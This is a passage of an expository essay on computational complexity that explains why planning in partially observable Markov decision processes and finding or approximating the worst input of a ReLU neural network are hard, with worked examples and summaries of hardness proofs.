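*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) uses the example of deciding when to feed a baby. The carer cannot see hunger and knows only whether the baby is fussing and how long ago it last ate. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models tasks like this. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP, plus a set of observations and a probability $K(y \mid s)$ of seeing observation $y$ in state $s$. The planner knows all these numbers in advance but cannot see the current state.

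Suppose that in any hour a hungry baby cries with probability 80%, and a baby that is not hungry cries with probability 20%. A baby that is not hungry becomes hungry within the hour with probability 25%, and a hungry one stays hungry until someone feeds it. The carer's belief state is the probability of each state given everything the carer has done and observed so far. If the carer put the chance of hunger at 20% an hour ago and has not fed the baby since, the chance is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%, before the carer listens. If the baby cries, Bayes' rule raises it to

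$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.73.$$

If the baby is quiet, the chance falls to about 14%.

A stationary policy chooses the action from only the current observation, for example by feeding the baby whenever it cries. A time-dependent policy can also use the clock, for example by ignoring any crying before nine o'clock. A history-dependent policy can also use every earlier observation, for example by feeding the baby only after two straight hours of crying. When the agent sees the state and the task has no last step, some stationary policy is optimal. When the state is hidden, remembering earlier observations can make a policy much better.

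Memory also makes planning computationally demanding. With $A$ actions and $O$ observations, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by $AO$. The carer has two actions and two observations, so one day of hourly decisions produces $4^{24}$ histories, or about 280 trillion. A history-dependent policy may need a separate instruction for each history.

A planner can work with beliefs instead of histories, because two histories that lead to the same belief at the same time call for the same action. The carer's belief is a single number, and rounding it to multiples of 1/20 leaves only 21 beliefs to plan for. But with $S$ states a belief consists of $S$ probabilities, and the rounding errors add up. To keep the total error within the same 0.1 for 20 states, the same kind of grid needs steps of 1/380 and contains about $10^{32}$ beliefs. Researchers call the growth in the number of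 histories the curse of history, and the growth in the number of beliefs as states are added the curse of dimensionality.

### Why settling for less does not help

A planner might avoid both problems by accepting a policy that earns, say, half of the best possible reward. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011; first appeared in 2001) shows that finding such a policy is no easier in general. The table gives the paper's results. "Any ratio" means that the result holds for every finite ratio, however weak the guarantee. A finite horizon has as many steps as there are states.

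| What the agent sees | Policy | Horizon | Guarantee sought | Can a fast algorithm give it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of the state | Stationary | Finite | Any ratio | Not unless P = NP |
| Signs of the state | Stationary | Finite | At least as good as the average policy | Not unless P = NP |
| Signs of the state | Time-dependent | Finite | Any ratio | Not unless P = NP |
| Signs of the state | History-dependent | Finite | Any ratio | Not unless P = PSPACE |
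| Signs of the state | Stationary | Infinite | Any ratio | Not unless P = NP |
| Signs of the state | Time-dependent | Infinite | Any ratio | No algorithm can, fast or slow |
| Nothing | Time-dependent | Finite | Any ratio | Not unless P = NP |
| The state | Stationary | Finite | Fixed additive error | Yes, but the problem is P-hard |
| The state, compactly described | Stationary | Finite | Fixed additive error | No (EXP-hard) |

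A P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in P. It may still have a fast algorithm, but P-hardness suggests that parallel computers would not speed that algorithm up much.

The proof for stationary policies turns a 3-SAT formula into a POMDP with one state for each place where a variable appears in the formula. The agent observes which variable it has reached but not which clause it is in, and its action sets the variable to true or false. If that value satisfies the clause, the process moves to the first variable of the next clause. Otherwise it moves to the next variable of the same clause, or ends with reward 0 if there is none. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it satisfies every clause.

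Suppose a formula has the clauses "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or z". A policy that answers true for x and y and false for z passes the first clause at once, but all three of its answers fail in the second, so it earns 0. If it answers false for y instead, it passes both clauses. A stationary policy must give the same answer each time it sees the same variable, so each such policy corresponds to an assignment and earns 1 exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula.

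Every stationary policy therefore has value 0 or 1. An algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the best possible value would have to return a policy of value 1 whenever one existed. Computing a stationary policy's value takes polynomial time, so running the algorithm and evaluating its answer would decide 3-SAT. This rules out a guarantee of any finite approximation ratio or any additive error below 1.

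The argument also works when failure has a value above zero. To rule out a guarantee of a tenth of the optimum, Lusena and colleagues set the reward to 1 for failure and 20 for success. On a satisfiable formula, the algorithm must then return a policy with a value of at least 2, which no failing policy has. The original construction also explains the result about average policies. If only one assignment in a million works, the average policy has a millionth of the optimal value, and only the optimal policy does at least as well.

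An agent that knows the time could beat this construction, because the time would reveal which clause it had reached and let it answer differently in each. For time-dependent policies, the paper therefore uses a POMDP in which the agent observes nothing. The process picks one of $m$ clauses at random, the agent sets the variables one by one, and it succeeds if it has satisfied the chosen clause. An assignment that satisfies the whole formula always succeeds. If no such assignment exists, every policy fails with probability at least $1/m$, but with ten clauses a policy may still succeed with probability 0.9. Checking whether the success probability is positive therefore can't distinguish the two cases, so the proof widens the gap between them. It chains $m^2$ copies together and gives a reward only if the agent succeeds in all of them. With ten clauses and no satisfying assignment, the chance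 of this is at most $0.9^{100}$, which is below 0.00003.

For history-dependent policies, the construction becomes a game against chance. The agent sets some variables, coin tosses set the others, and the agent sees each result before its next choice. Afterwards, the agent has to repeat the values while the process checks the formula. The agent could cheat by changing its answers, so the hidden state records one variable, and the agent is excluded from all later rounds if it contradicts the recorded value. Over enough rounds, cheating gains too little to matter. Since writing down a history-dependent policy can take exponential space, the theorem is about computing the best achievable reward, and it shows that even approximating this reward is PSPACE-hard.

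Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) showed how to encode any computer program in a POMDP with an infinite horizon and average reward per step. If the program halts, some time-dependent policy earns almost 1 per step, and otherwise every policy earns almost 0. An algorithm that approximated the best average reward closely enough to distinguish these cases would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. This result does not depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP.

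All of these theorems concern guarantees that hold on every instance. Lusena and colleagues point out that existing algorithms quickly find near-optimal solutions to many particular POMDPs. In one well-known maze problem, for example, an optimal policy needs only one bit of memory. They advise developers to stop trying to guarantee both speed and near-optimality, and they think experiments may be the most appropriate way to judge a fast planner. This leaves users to choose between exact algorithms, which take exponential time in the worst case, and quick rules such as acting as though the most likely state were the true one, which may do badly without warning.

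### When a short description hides too many states

In the last row of the table, the agent sees the state perfectly. A system with $n$ yes/no features has $2^n$ states, but a designer can often describe it briefly by stating how each feature's next value depends on the action and a few other features. Dynamic programming still takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number is now exponential in the length of the description. Lusena and colleagues prove that finding a policy within a fixed additive error of the optimum is EXP-hard here, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists even if P = NP.

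The proof starts from a logic circuit. The agent begins at the output gate and moves backwards through the circuit. At an OR gate it chooses which input to follow, and at an AND gate the input is picked at random. It earns a reward if it ends at an input with value 1. The agent can guarantee the reward if the circuit outputs 1; otherwise, every policy has some chance of ending at a 0. (NOT gates swap these roles.) A short description can encode an exponentially large circuit, and evaluating such circuits is EXP-hard.

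This result is weak because it depends on extremely large rewards. When the circuit outputs 0, a policy may fail on only one of a doubly exponential number of routes. For such a rare failure to lower the policy's value by more than the allowed error, the proof uses rewards so large that writing one out would take exponential space. If all rewards were between 0 and 1, the difference would be negligible, and the argument would not rule out a useful additive guarantee. The argument also does not rule out an algorithm with some fixed ratio, as noted in the paper for additive results in general. The results for hidden states do not depend on large rewards, since their constructions work with rewards of 0 and 1.

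### Observability and short memory

In the POMDP that proves the result for time-dependent policies, the agent receives no information about the secret clause. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, noticed the same feature in an older hardness proof and asked whether planning becomes easier if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Let $Kp$ be the distribution of the next observation when the state has distribution $p$. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for any two distributions $p$ and $q$ over states,

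$$\|Kp - Kq\|_1 \;\ge\; \gamma\,\|p - q\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ must predict observations that differ, by at least a fraction γ as much. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2, however many states there are. For the carer, γ is 0.6, the difference between the two probabilities of crying.

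The condition must hold for distributions over states, not just for single states. Golowich and colleagues build hard POMDPs in which any two states produce clearly different observations. Each clause of a formula has two states, and one produces exactly the observations that the other does not. An agent that considers the two equally likely expects the same uniform mixture of observations for every clause, so it learns nothing about which clause it faces.

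For γ-observable POMDPs with $S$ states and $H$ steps, they give an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the optimum in time

$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$, with each reward between 0 and 1. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. If $n$ is 1,000, then $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, compared with about $10^{301}$ for $2^n$ and $10^9$ for $n^3$. Such an algorithm is far better than an exponential one and may still be much too slow to run.

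The algorithm relies on old information losing its value. Suppose a babysitter takes over from the carer. The babysitter knows nothing and puts the chance that the baby is hungry at 50%, while the carer puts it at 20%. After an hour without a feed, these beliefs rise to 62.5% and 40%. If the baby then cries, they rise to 87% and 73%, and if it is quiet, they fall to 29% and 14%. Either way, the gap has shrunk from 30 points to about 15. After enough hours, the babysitter's belief is almost as good as the carer's.

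The planner therefore forgets everything before the last $L$ steps. It pretends that its belief at that point was uniform and updates it with the actions and observations since then. There are only about $(OA)^L$ such windows, and dynamic programming can go through them all. To prove that this works, Golowich and colleagues have to show that the true belief $b$ and the approximate belief $b'$ come together quickly. One measure of their difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, which is zero only when they are equal. State transitions never increase it, and an observation reduces it on average:

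$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{after})\big] \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,b') - \mathrm{KL}(Kb\,\|\,Kb').$$

Observability makes the last term positive whenever the beliefs differ. This argument alone proves a decline so slow that the window would have to be longer than the whole task. A more intricate argument with a different measure shows that the difference between the beliefs shrinks exponentially on average, so $L$ only has to grow with the logarithm of $SH/\varepsilon$.

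The proof guarantees a reduction by a factor of only $1 - \gamma^4/2^{40}$ per step, so even with perfect observations the bound takes about a trillion steps to fall by a factor of three. Beliefs in the babysitter example converge much faster. The theorem establishes how planning time scales but doesn't give a practical window length.

### Decodability

Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a condition that is easier to interpret. A decoder is a rule, possibly randomised, that guesses the state from a single observation. Let $D(s \mid y)$ be the probability that it guesses $s$ after observation $y$. The observations are ρ-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least ρ in every state:

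$$\sum_y K(y \mid s)\,D(s \mid y) \;\ge\; \rho \qquad \text{for every } s.$$

The carer can guess "hungry" when the baby cries and "not hungry" otherwise, which gives ρ = 0.8. Guessing at random among S states always gives ρ = 1/S, so the condition is useful only when ρ stays well above 1/S as S grows.

For any fixed ρ, they find a policy within ε of the optimum in time at most

$$\text{poly}(\text{input size}) \cdot \Big(\frac{C_1\,AOSH}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho},$$

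which is also quasi-polynomial. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a related condition, and the researchers extended it to decodability.

The agent treats the decoder's guess as an extra observation. If a guess were certain to be right, the agent could discard everything before it and compute its belief from that state onwards. No guess is certain, but over enough steps at least one is very likely to be right. The agent therefore stores the last $L$ steps and, for each, the probability that the most recent correct guess happened there. Its belief is a weighted average of at most $L$ candidate beliefs, each starting from a different guess. Rounding the weights leaves a finite number of memory states, and dynamic programming can then compute a policy over them.

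The paper's informal estimate of the required $L$ is $\log(1/\delta)/\rho$, where δ is the acceptable chance that every guess in the window is wrong. For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is 4.6/0.5, or about 9 steps. A direct calculation shows that seven steps are enough, because the chance that $L$ guesses are all wrong is $0.5^L$, which is 0.016 for six steps and 0.008 for seven.

The full proof needs a longer memory. It counts correct guesses only at the rate ρ/2, which raises the seven steps to 17, and it must also keep errors small over the whole task. For ρ = 0.5, a task of 100 steps and a permitted loss of 1 in total reward, the formula gives $L = 43$. Even with only two states, two actions and two observations, there can be almost $10^{39}$ different windows of that length. A grid over beliefs would be far better for a problem this small, and the new algorithm gains an advantage only as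 the number of states grows.

Decodability covers tasks that observability and short memory do not. In one example from the paper, the states form two groups of $n$, and the state never leaves its group. Half the time, the agent sees a pair of states, one from each group, that includes the true state. Picking one of the pair at random is right half the time, so ρ is at least 1/4. The rest of the time, the agent sees one of two symbols that barely distinguish the groups. With $n = 10{,}000$, one symbol has a probability of 50.25% in one group and 49.75% in the other. Learning the group takes a number of observations proportional to $n$, so a planner with a short window would keep discarding evidence it still needs. In the new method, the weights preserve this evidence after the observations have left the window.

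Every γ-observable POMDP is also at least $\gamma^2/9$-decodable, so the new theorem covers all the tasks of the old one. This bound can be very loose. For the carer, it gives 0.04, although the true value is 0.8. The older algorithm also has a better running time when there are many steps.

### Why the planning time is not polynomial

Golowich and colleagues also proved a lower bound that, for fixed γ, matches their algorithm's dependence on problem size, but it does not match the algorithm's dependence on γ. They turn a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables into a long series of trials. Each trial picks a clause at random, and the agent must satisfy it by setting the variables in blocks. A sensor reveals the whole state with probability γ at each step, so the agent usually learns which clause it faces. When the sensor occasionally reveals nothing for an entire trial, the agent can be sure of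 succeeding only with an assignment that satisfies every clause. With enough trials, an agent facing an unsatisfiable formula fails at least half the time.

Let $K$ be the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps in the resulting POMDP. For fixed γ, $K$ is about $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ for some constant $c$, so $(\log K)^2$ is proportional to $n$. A planner that ran in time $K^{o(\log K)}$ would therefore solve 3-SAT in time $2^{o(n)}$, which contradicts ETH. Dobson and colleagues apply the same bound to decodable POMDPs, since a fixed γ implies a fixed ρ.

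The faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refuted ETH, so this argument no longer proves the bound as stated, although Dobson and colleagues still give the bound under ETH. Most of the bound still follows if the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) holds. A planner with running time $K^{(\log K)^{1-\delta}}$, for any fixed δ > 0, would solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n^{1-\delta/2})}$, which SH rules out. Under SH, therefore, no polynomial-time planner exists even for POMDPs with a fixed level of observability, and the exponent $\log K$ cannot be reduced to any smaller power of $\log K$.

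### Which tasks qualify

Someone with a particular task first needs to know its γ or ρ. Finding the best ρ is a linear programme, because the condition on $D$ consists of linear inequalities, and it can be solved in time polynomial in the numbers of states and observations. A user can therefore check decodability exactly for any task whose states fit in a table, but a system with 40 yes/no features has too many states for this. Finding the best γ is NP-hard. Dobson and colleagues prove this by encoding the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with few links between them, relative to the sizes of the groups.

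Golowich and colleagues defend their condition by arguing that designers can often improve what an agent observes, even when they cannot change how the world behaves. For example, a carer cannot change how quickly a baby gets hungry but can measure how much milk it drinks. A robot whose position sensor works half the time meets both conditions, whatever the size of the building.

The theorem helps much less with tasks in which each observation reveals a small part of a large hidden state. Observability requires at least as many possible observations as states. Decodability does not, but adding up the decoder's success probabilities over all states shows that ρ is at most $O/S$. In a game of Battleship with a single five-square ship on a board of 100 squares, the ship has 120 possible positions and a shot either hits or misses, so ρ is at most 2/120, or 1/60. For δ = 0.01, the informal estimate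 then gives a memory of about 276 steps, more than the number of squares on the board. The planner would have to remember the entire game, so the theorem offers no saving. A full fleet has far more possible positions, so its ρ is even smaller.

States that look alike are also a problem. If an early stage of a disease produces exactly the same test results as good health, then γ is 0 and the observability theorem does not apply. The decodability condition can still hold, because a decoder can guess between the two states and be right half the time. With 20 such hidden yes/no facts, however, ρ is at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

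Both conditions apply to each observation separately. However, a doctor or a robot often identifies the state by combining many weak observations, or by taking actions only to gain information. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a condition on several consecutive observations would also allow quasi-polynomial planning.

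## Why a neural network's worst input is hard to find or approximate

The hardness proofs for POMDPs turn a logical formula into a decision process. Similar proofs turn a formula into a neural network with one input for each variable, built so that its worst input is an assignment that satisfies the formula. So unless P = NP, no efficient method finds the worst input of every network. Related constructions show that no efficient method can guarantee coming close to it either.

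### The exact problem

A tester has a ReLU network, a set of permitted inputs and a set of unwanted outputs, with both sets described by linear inequalities such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 or y ≥ 3. The tester wants to know whether any permitted input produces an unwanted output. This is the verification problem in reverse, since the network is safe if no such input exists. A fast method for answering such questions would also find the greatest possible loss. The tester would ask whether the loss can reach the middle of its range, then repeat the question in the half that contains the maximum. Twenty questions would locate the maximum to within a millionth of the range.

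In their 2017 paper introducing the verification tool Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues stated that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and is NP-hard. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the arguments for both claims and repaired them.

For the first claim, Katz and colleagues used the bad input as the short proof, since anyone can check it by running the network. But inputs are real numbers, and their argument did not rule out that every bad input has an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which units are active. Once this list is fixed, the question becomes a set of linear inequalities, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. By a standard result, if these inequalities have a solution, they have one with a polynomial number of digits, so the original argument also works.

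The second claim runs into the problem that a logical variable is true or false, while a network's input can be anything in between. Katz and colleagues added units that compute

$$\max(0,\,\varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\,x + \varepsilon - 1)$$

and intended a value between 0 and ε to show that $x$ is close to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1, however, $x = 0.5$ gives 0 and passes the test. Sälzer and Lange use $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$ instead, which is 0 only at 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues also corrected this part in a longer version of their paper.) Some hidden units in these proofs merely pass on a number $z$ unchanged. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains, two ReLU units can replace each of them, because $z = \max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$.

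### A formula as a network

Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their construction can be read as a sum of penalties. Here 1 means true, 0 means false, and ReLU(z) is max(0, z). The clause "a or b" has the penalty ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 if both variables are 0, and 0 if either is 1. For "not a", the formula uses 1 − a in place of a.

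Take the three clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "not b". The total penalty is

$$P(a,b) = \text{ReLU}(1-a-b) + \text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b) + \min(a, 1-a) + \min(b, 1-b).$$

The last two terms penalize fractional values. Each is 0 when its variable is 0 or 1 and rises to 1/2 halfway between. ReLU units can compute them, because min(x, 1 − x) equals x − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2).

| a | b | Clause penalties | Fraction terms | Total |
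| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 + 0 + 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |

Every assignment violates one clause and has a total of 1. The last row shows why the fraction terms are necessary. Without them, setting both variables to 1/2 would give a total of only 1/2.

The total is at least 1 everywhere in the square. The first two penalties add up to at least (1 − a − b) + (a − b) = 1 − 2b. If b is at most 1/2, adding the third penalty and b's fraction term gives at least 1 − 2b + b + b = 1. If b is at least 1/2, the third penalty and b's fraction term alone add up to b + (1 − b) = 1. Without the clause "not b", the minimum is 0, for example at a = 0 and b = 1. We can therefore tell from the minimum whether the formula is satisfiable.

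The same argument works for every 3-SAT formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding each input of any point to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause. If rounding moves the variables in that clause by a total of $D$, then at the original point the clause has a penalty of $\text{ReLU}(1 - D)$ and the fraction terms of its variables add up to $D$, so the total $P$ is at least 1. Sälzer and Lange's network outputs $n/2 - P$ for a formula with $n$ variables, so it can reach $n/2$ only if the formula is satisfiable.

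For general formulas, the fraction terms need a larger weight for the minimum to equal the smallest number of violated clauses. For example, if a formula lists each of the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" ten times, every assignment violates ten clauses. But setting both variables to 1/2 makes every clause penalty 0, and the fraction terms add only 1, for a total of 1. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses an equivalent network that weights each fraction term by the number of times its variable appears in the formula. The minimum is then exactly the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates.

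Proving a network unsafe is easier than proving it safe, because a single bad input is a short proof that it is unsafe. If every safe network also had a short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal. If they are right, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, so even unlimited computing time would not produce one.

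### The smallest change that alters a decision

A tester might accept an approximate answer, such as a certified radius that is at least half the minimum adversarial distortion. Weng and colleagues encode Set Cover as a network to show that guaranteeing such an approximation can also be computationally intractable.

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each set, and all inputs start at 0. With $d$ sets and δ = 1/d, it first transforms each input $u_j$ into

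$$t_j = \text{ReLU}(u_j - 1 + \delta) - \text{ReLU}(\delta - u_j).$$

This value is negative when $u_j$ is below δ, and positive only when $u_j$ is above 1 − δ. For each element, the network takes the largest $t_j$ among the sets that contain it. It then outputs the smallest of these maxima. (ReLU units can compute a maximum because max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p).) The output is positive exactly when every element lies in some set whose input is above 1 − δ. An attacker can change the decision from negative to positive only by raising the inputs of every set in some cover almost to 1.

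In the earlier testing example, test A reveals failure modes {1,2,3,4}, B reveals {1,2,5} and C reveals {3,4,6}. The corresponding network has three inputs and δ = 1/3, and its output starts at −1/3. Raising only A's input to 1 does not change the output, because A does not reveal failure modes 5 and 6. Raising B's and C's inputs to 1 gives an output of 1/3. The sum of the changes, called the ℓ1 norm, is then 2, which is the size of the smallest cover. Raising both inputs to any values above 2/3 is enough, so the minimum distortion is 4/3. With a thousand sets, each raised input would have to exceed 0.999, and the minimum distortion would almost equal the size of the smallest cover.

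A method that estimated the minimum distortion within a factor α would therefore estimate the size of the smallest cover within almost the same factor. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can do this for every instance of Set Cover with a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of elements and o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as n grows. The limit applies to certificates as well as attacks, because multiplying a certified radius by its guaranteed ratio α gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion that is within a factor α of the true value.

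Weng and colleagues state this limit with $n$ as the number of neurons, but in their proof $n$ is the number of elements, and the network needs more neurons than that. If it has $n^2$ neurons, for example, the proof rules out only approximation factors up to half the natural logarithm of the number of neurons.

The proof also depends on the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes and so counts the chosen sets. If the size of an attack is its largest single change, choosing one set gives the same size as choosing all of them, and the construction proves nothing. Under the Euclidean norm, choosing $r$ sets gives an attack of size $\sqrt{r}$, so the same network rules out only approximation factors up to about $\sqrt{\ln n}$. For a million elements this is 3.7, compared with 13.8 for ℓ1.

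A second version of the theorem assumes ETH. Under that assumption, even an algorithm with running time $2^{o(n^c)}$ cannot achieve the ratio, for some unspecified constant $c$ between 0 and 1. The faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refuted ETH, but the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis gives a very similar result. For any fixed fraction of the limit, such as 0.99 ln n, a polynomial-time translation converts 3-SAT to Set Cover and then to the network problem. Under the hypothesis, approximation within that factor therefore takes more than $2^{n^c}$ time for some $c > 0$. This is nearly as strong as the original theorem, which also left $c$ unspecified.

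### The largest output

For the greatest output of a network, efficient algorithms cannot guarantee any finite ratio at all. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. They start from a graph whose links have positive or negative whole-number weights. The task is to split the nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have a total weight above zero. The network has one input for each node and computes

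$$\phi(x) = \sum_{\text{links } ij} w_{ij}\,\big[\text{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \text{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)\big] = \sum_{\text{links } ij} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|.$$

If the inputs are 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the output is the total weight of the links between the groups.

Fractional inputs offer no advantage over inputs of 0 and 1. Suppose a graph has three nodes, with weight 3 on the link AB and −1 on each of BC and AC. The inputs 0, 0.6 and 1 for A, B and C give an output of 1.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4. A random threshold between 0 and 1 splits the nodes into those below it and those above it. With probability 60%, it separates A from B and C, for a weight of 2. Otherwise it separates C from A and B, for a weight of −2. The average weight is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, the same as the output. Every output for inputs between 0 and 1 is an average of this kind, so if the output is positive, some split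 has positive weight.

The greatest output is therefore at least 1 if some split has positive weight and 0 otherwise, since equal inputs always give 0. An approximation within any finite ratio would be enough to tell which case holds. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2025), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, state the consequence for constant factors. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, state it for every multiplicative factor.

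This result depends on negative weights. If all the weights are positive, the greatest output is the value of the best split in Max-Cut, and semidefinite programming achieves a ratio of about 1.14. With negative weights, large gains and losses can almost cancel, leaving a small optimum. An error that is small compared with the gains may then be larger than the optimum.

The problem remains NP-hard when the search is restricted to a small region. The network φ has no constant terms, so halving all its inputs halves its output. If its output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues move the origin to any chosen point by adjusting the constant terms, which proves that verification is hard on every set of inputs that contains a small ball. Checking only tiny changes to one photograph is therefore still NP-hard in general.

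### What "every factor" depends on

The result that rules out every approximation factor depends on where the loss is zero. In their 2026 proof, Froese and colleagues translate a version of Clique into a network whose maximum output, for a clique of ten nodes, is 55 if the clique exists and at most 54 if it does not. This gap rules out only ratios below 55/54, or about 1.02. They then subtract 54 from the output, which changes the two values to 1 and at most 0 and rules out every ratio.

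Adding a large constant to every loss makes a good approximation ratio easy to achieve but uninformative. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1. If the tester adds 99 to each, the worst loss is at most 100/99, or about 1.01, times the loss of any input, so a search that tries a single input achieves that ratio.

The theorem therefore matters most when a loss of zero has a meaning. If the loss is the amount by which a controller's output exceeds a limit, zero means that the controller respects the limit, and a search guaranteed to come within any finite ratio of the worst-case loss would be as hard as exact verification. A guaranteed ratio would not mean much for a loss that is a temperature in degrees Celsius, even if someone could prove one, because the zero of that scale is arbitrary.

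Approximating the network's greatest output can remain hard even when that output is not zero. Soltanalian uses Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. For a formula with $m$ clauses, the greatest output of Soltanalian's network is $m/3$ in the first case and at most $0.9m/3$ in the second. Approximating it within a factor below 1.11 is therefore NP-hard, even though both values may be large. Adding a fixed constant to the output barely changes the ratio for long formulas, because the gap between the two values grows with $m$.

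Additive guarantees do not depend on where zero is, but they are also hard to achieve. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves this for errors below 1/4 in networks that have four units per layer and run repeatedly on their own output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar gap for equally narrow networks with a single input.

### Why no algorithm matches the logarithm

For Set Cover, the greedy algorithm's guarantee matches the hardness limit of ln n. Someone who knew the sets underlying the networks that Weng and colleagues construct could use the same algorithm to find an attack within about a factor of ln n of the minimum. This factor is not achievable for networks in general, because adding one input to the network φ gives a much stronger hardness limit.

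Suppose the inputs are the pixels of an image, with brightness levels from 0 to 255, and the image starts completely black. Let the size of a change be the largest change to any pixel. With one extra pixel $z$, define

$$F(x, z) = \phi(x) - \tfrac12 + \text{ReLU}(z - 254).$$

The output for the black image is −1/2. If some split of the graph has positive weight, raising the pixels of one group by one level makes φ at least 1 and the output positive. If no split does, φ is never above 0, so the output becomes positive only when $z$ reaches 255. The smallest attack therefore changes pixels by 1 level or 255, and telling these cases apart is NP-hard. Since every attack on such an image has a size between 1 and 255, no efficient method can guarantee a better approximation factor than one that always gives the same estimate.

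With finer inputs, the limit also extends to other norms. Suppose the graph has $n$ nodes and the inputs are real numbers between 0 and $2^n + 1$. Replacing 254 with $2^n$ gives a minimum distortion of at most $n$ in the first case and more than $2^n$ in the second, even in the ℓ1 norm. (Dividing all inputs by the same number rescales them to between 0 and 1 without changing the ratio.) So unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any approximation factor that is polynomial in the size of the network. The logarithmic limit of Weng and colleagues is accurate for the networks they build from Set Cover but greatly understates the difficulty for networks in general.

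### Constructed networks and trained ones

All these proofs use networks designed to encode a formula or a graph. A trained network's weights come from fitting data, so its worst input might be much easier to find.

Sälzer and Lange prove that verifying a neural network is NP-hard even if every weight and constant is zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are. They argue that practical networks easily meet these conditions, but the result does not show that training combines such values into a network that is hard to verify.

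Soltanalian also analyzed mathematically whether the hard networks depend on perfectly balanced weights, in which case small random changes would make them easy. The analysis adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and constant, whose original values lie between −1 and 1. On average, this moves the output by less than $0.01m$ at any input, where $m$ is again the number of clauses. Every unsafe network in the construction exceeds the safety threshold by at least $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, and every safe one stays below it by at least the same amount. The noise therefore changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is under 0.04% for 64 clauses.

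So no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network with this noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. The proof needs Håstad's theorem because a gap of one clause would be too small. Soltanalian illustrated the difference by combining up to 128 copies of a small network and measuring how much noise the proof could tolerate. As the number of copies grew, the tolerable noise stayed near 0.0011 when every copy contained a contradiction, but fell to about 0.0000085 when only one did.

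These results make it unlikely that the problem is hard only because of particular numerical values, but they still concern networks whose structure an adversary chose before the noise was added. Soltanalian does not predict how long a verifier takes on a typical trained network. The theorem also does not rule out fast verification for networks with few inputs, special architectures, or trained networks with wide safety margins.

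## Restrictions that do and do not make the search easier

The hardness proofs for neural networks use many inputs, wide layers and weights of both signs. Removing one of these features only sometimes makes the search easier. Having very few inputs helps if the network is shallow. The search remains hard with narrow layers, and can even become undecidable for a network that runs repeatedly on its own output. For convex networks, some searches are easy and others are still hard.

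### Few inputs

Suppose a network has three inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ units. Each unit switches between active and inactive along a plane in the three-dimensional input space, where its weighted sum crosses zero. The planes cut this space into regions, and the network is linear within each one. A tester can list the regions, find the largest output in each by linear programming, and keep the largest overall.

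With few inputs, most combinations of active and inactive units never occur. For $d$ inputs, the number of regions is at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d},$$

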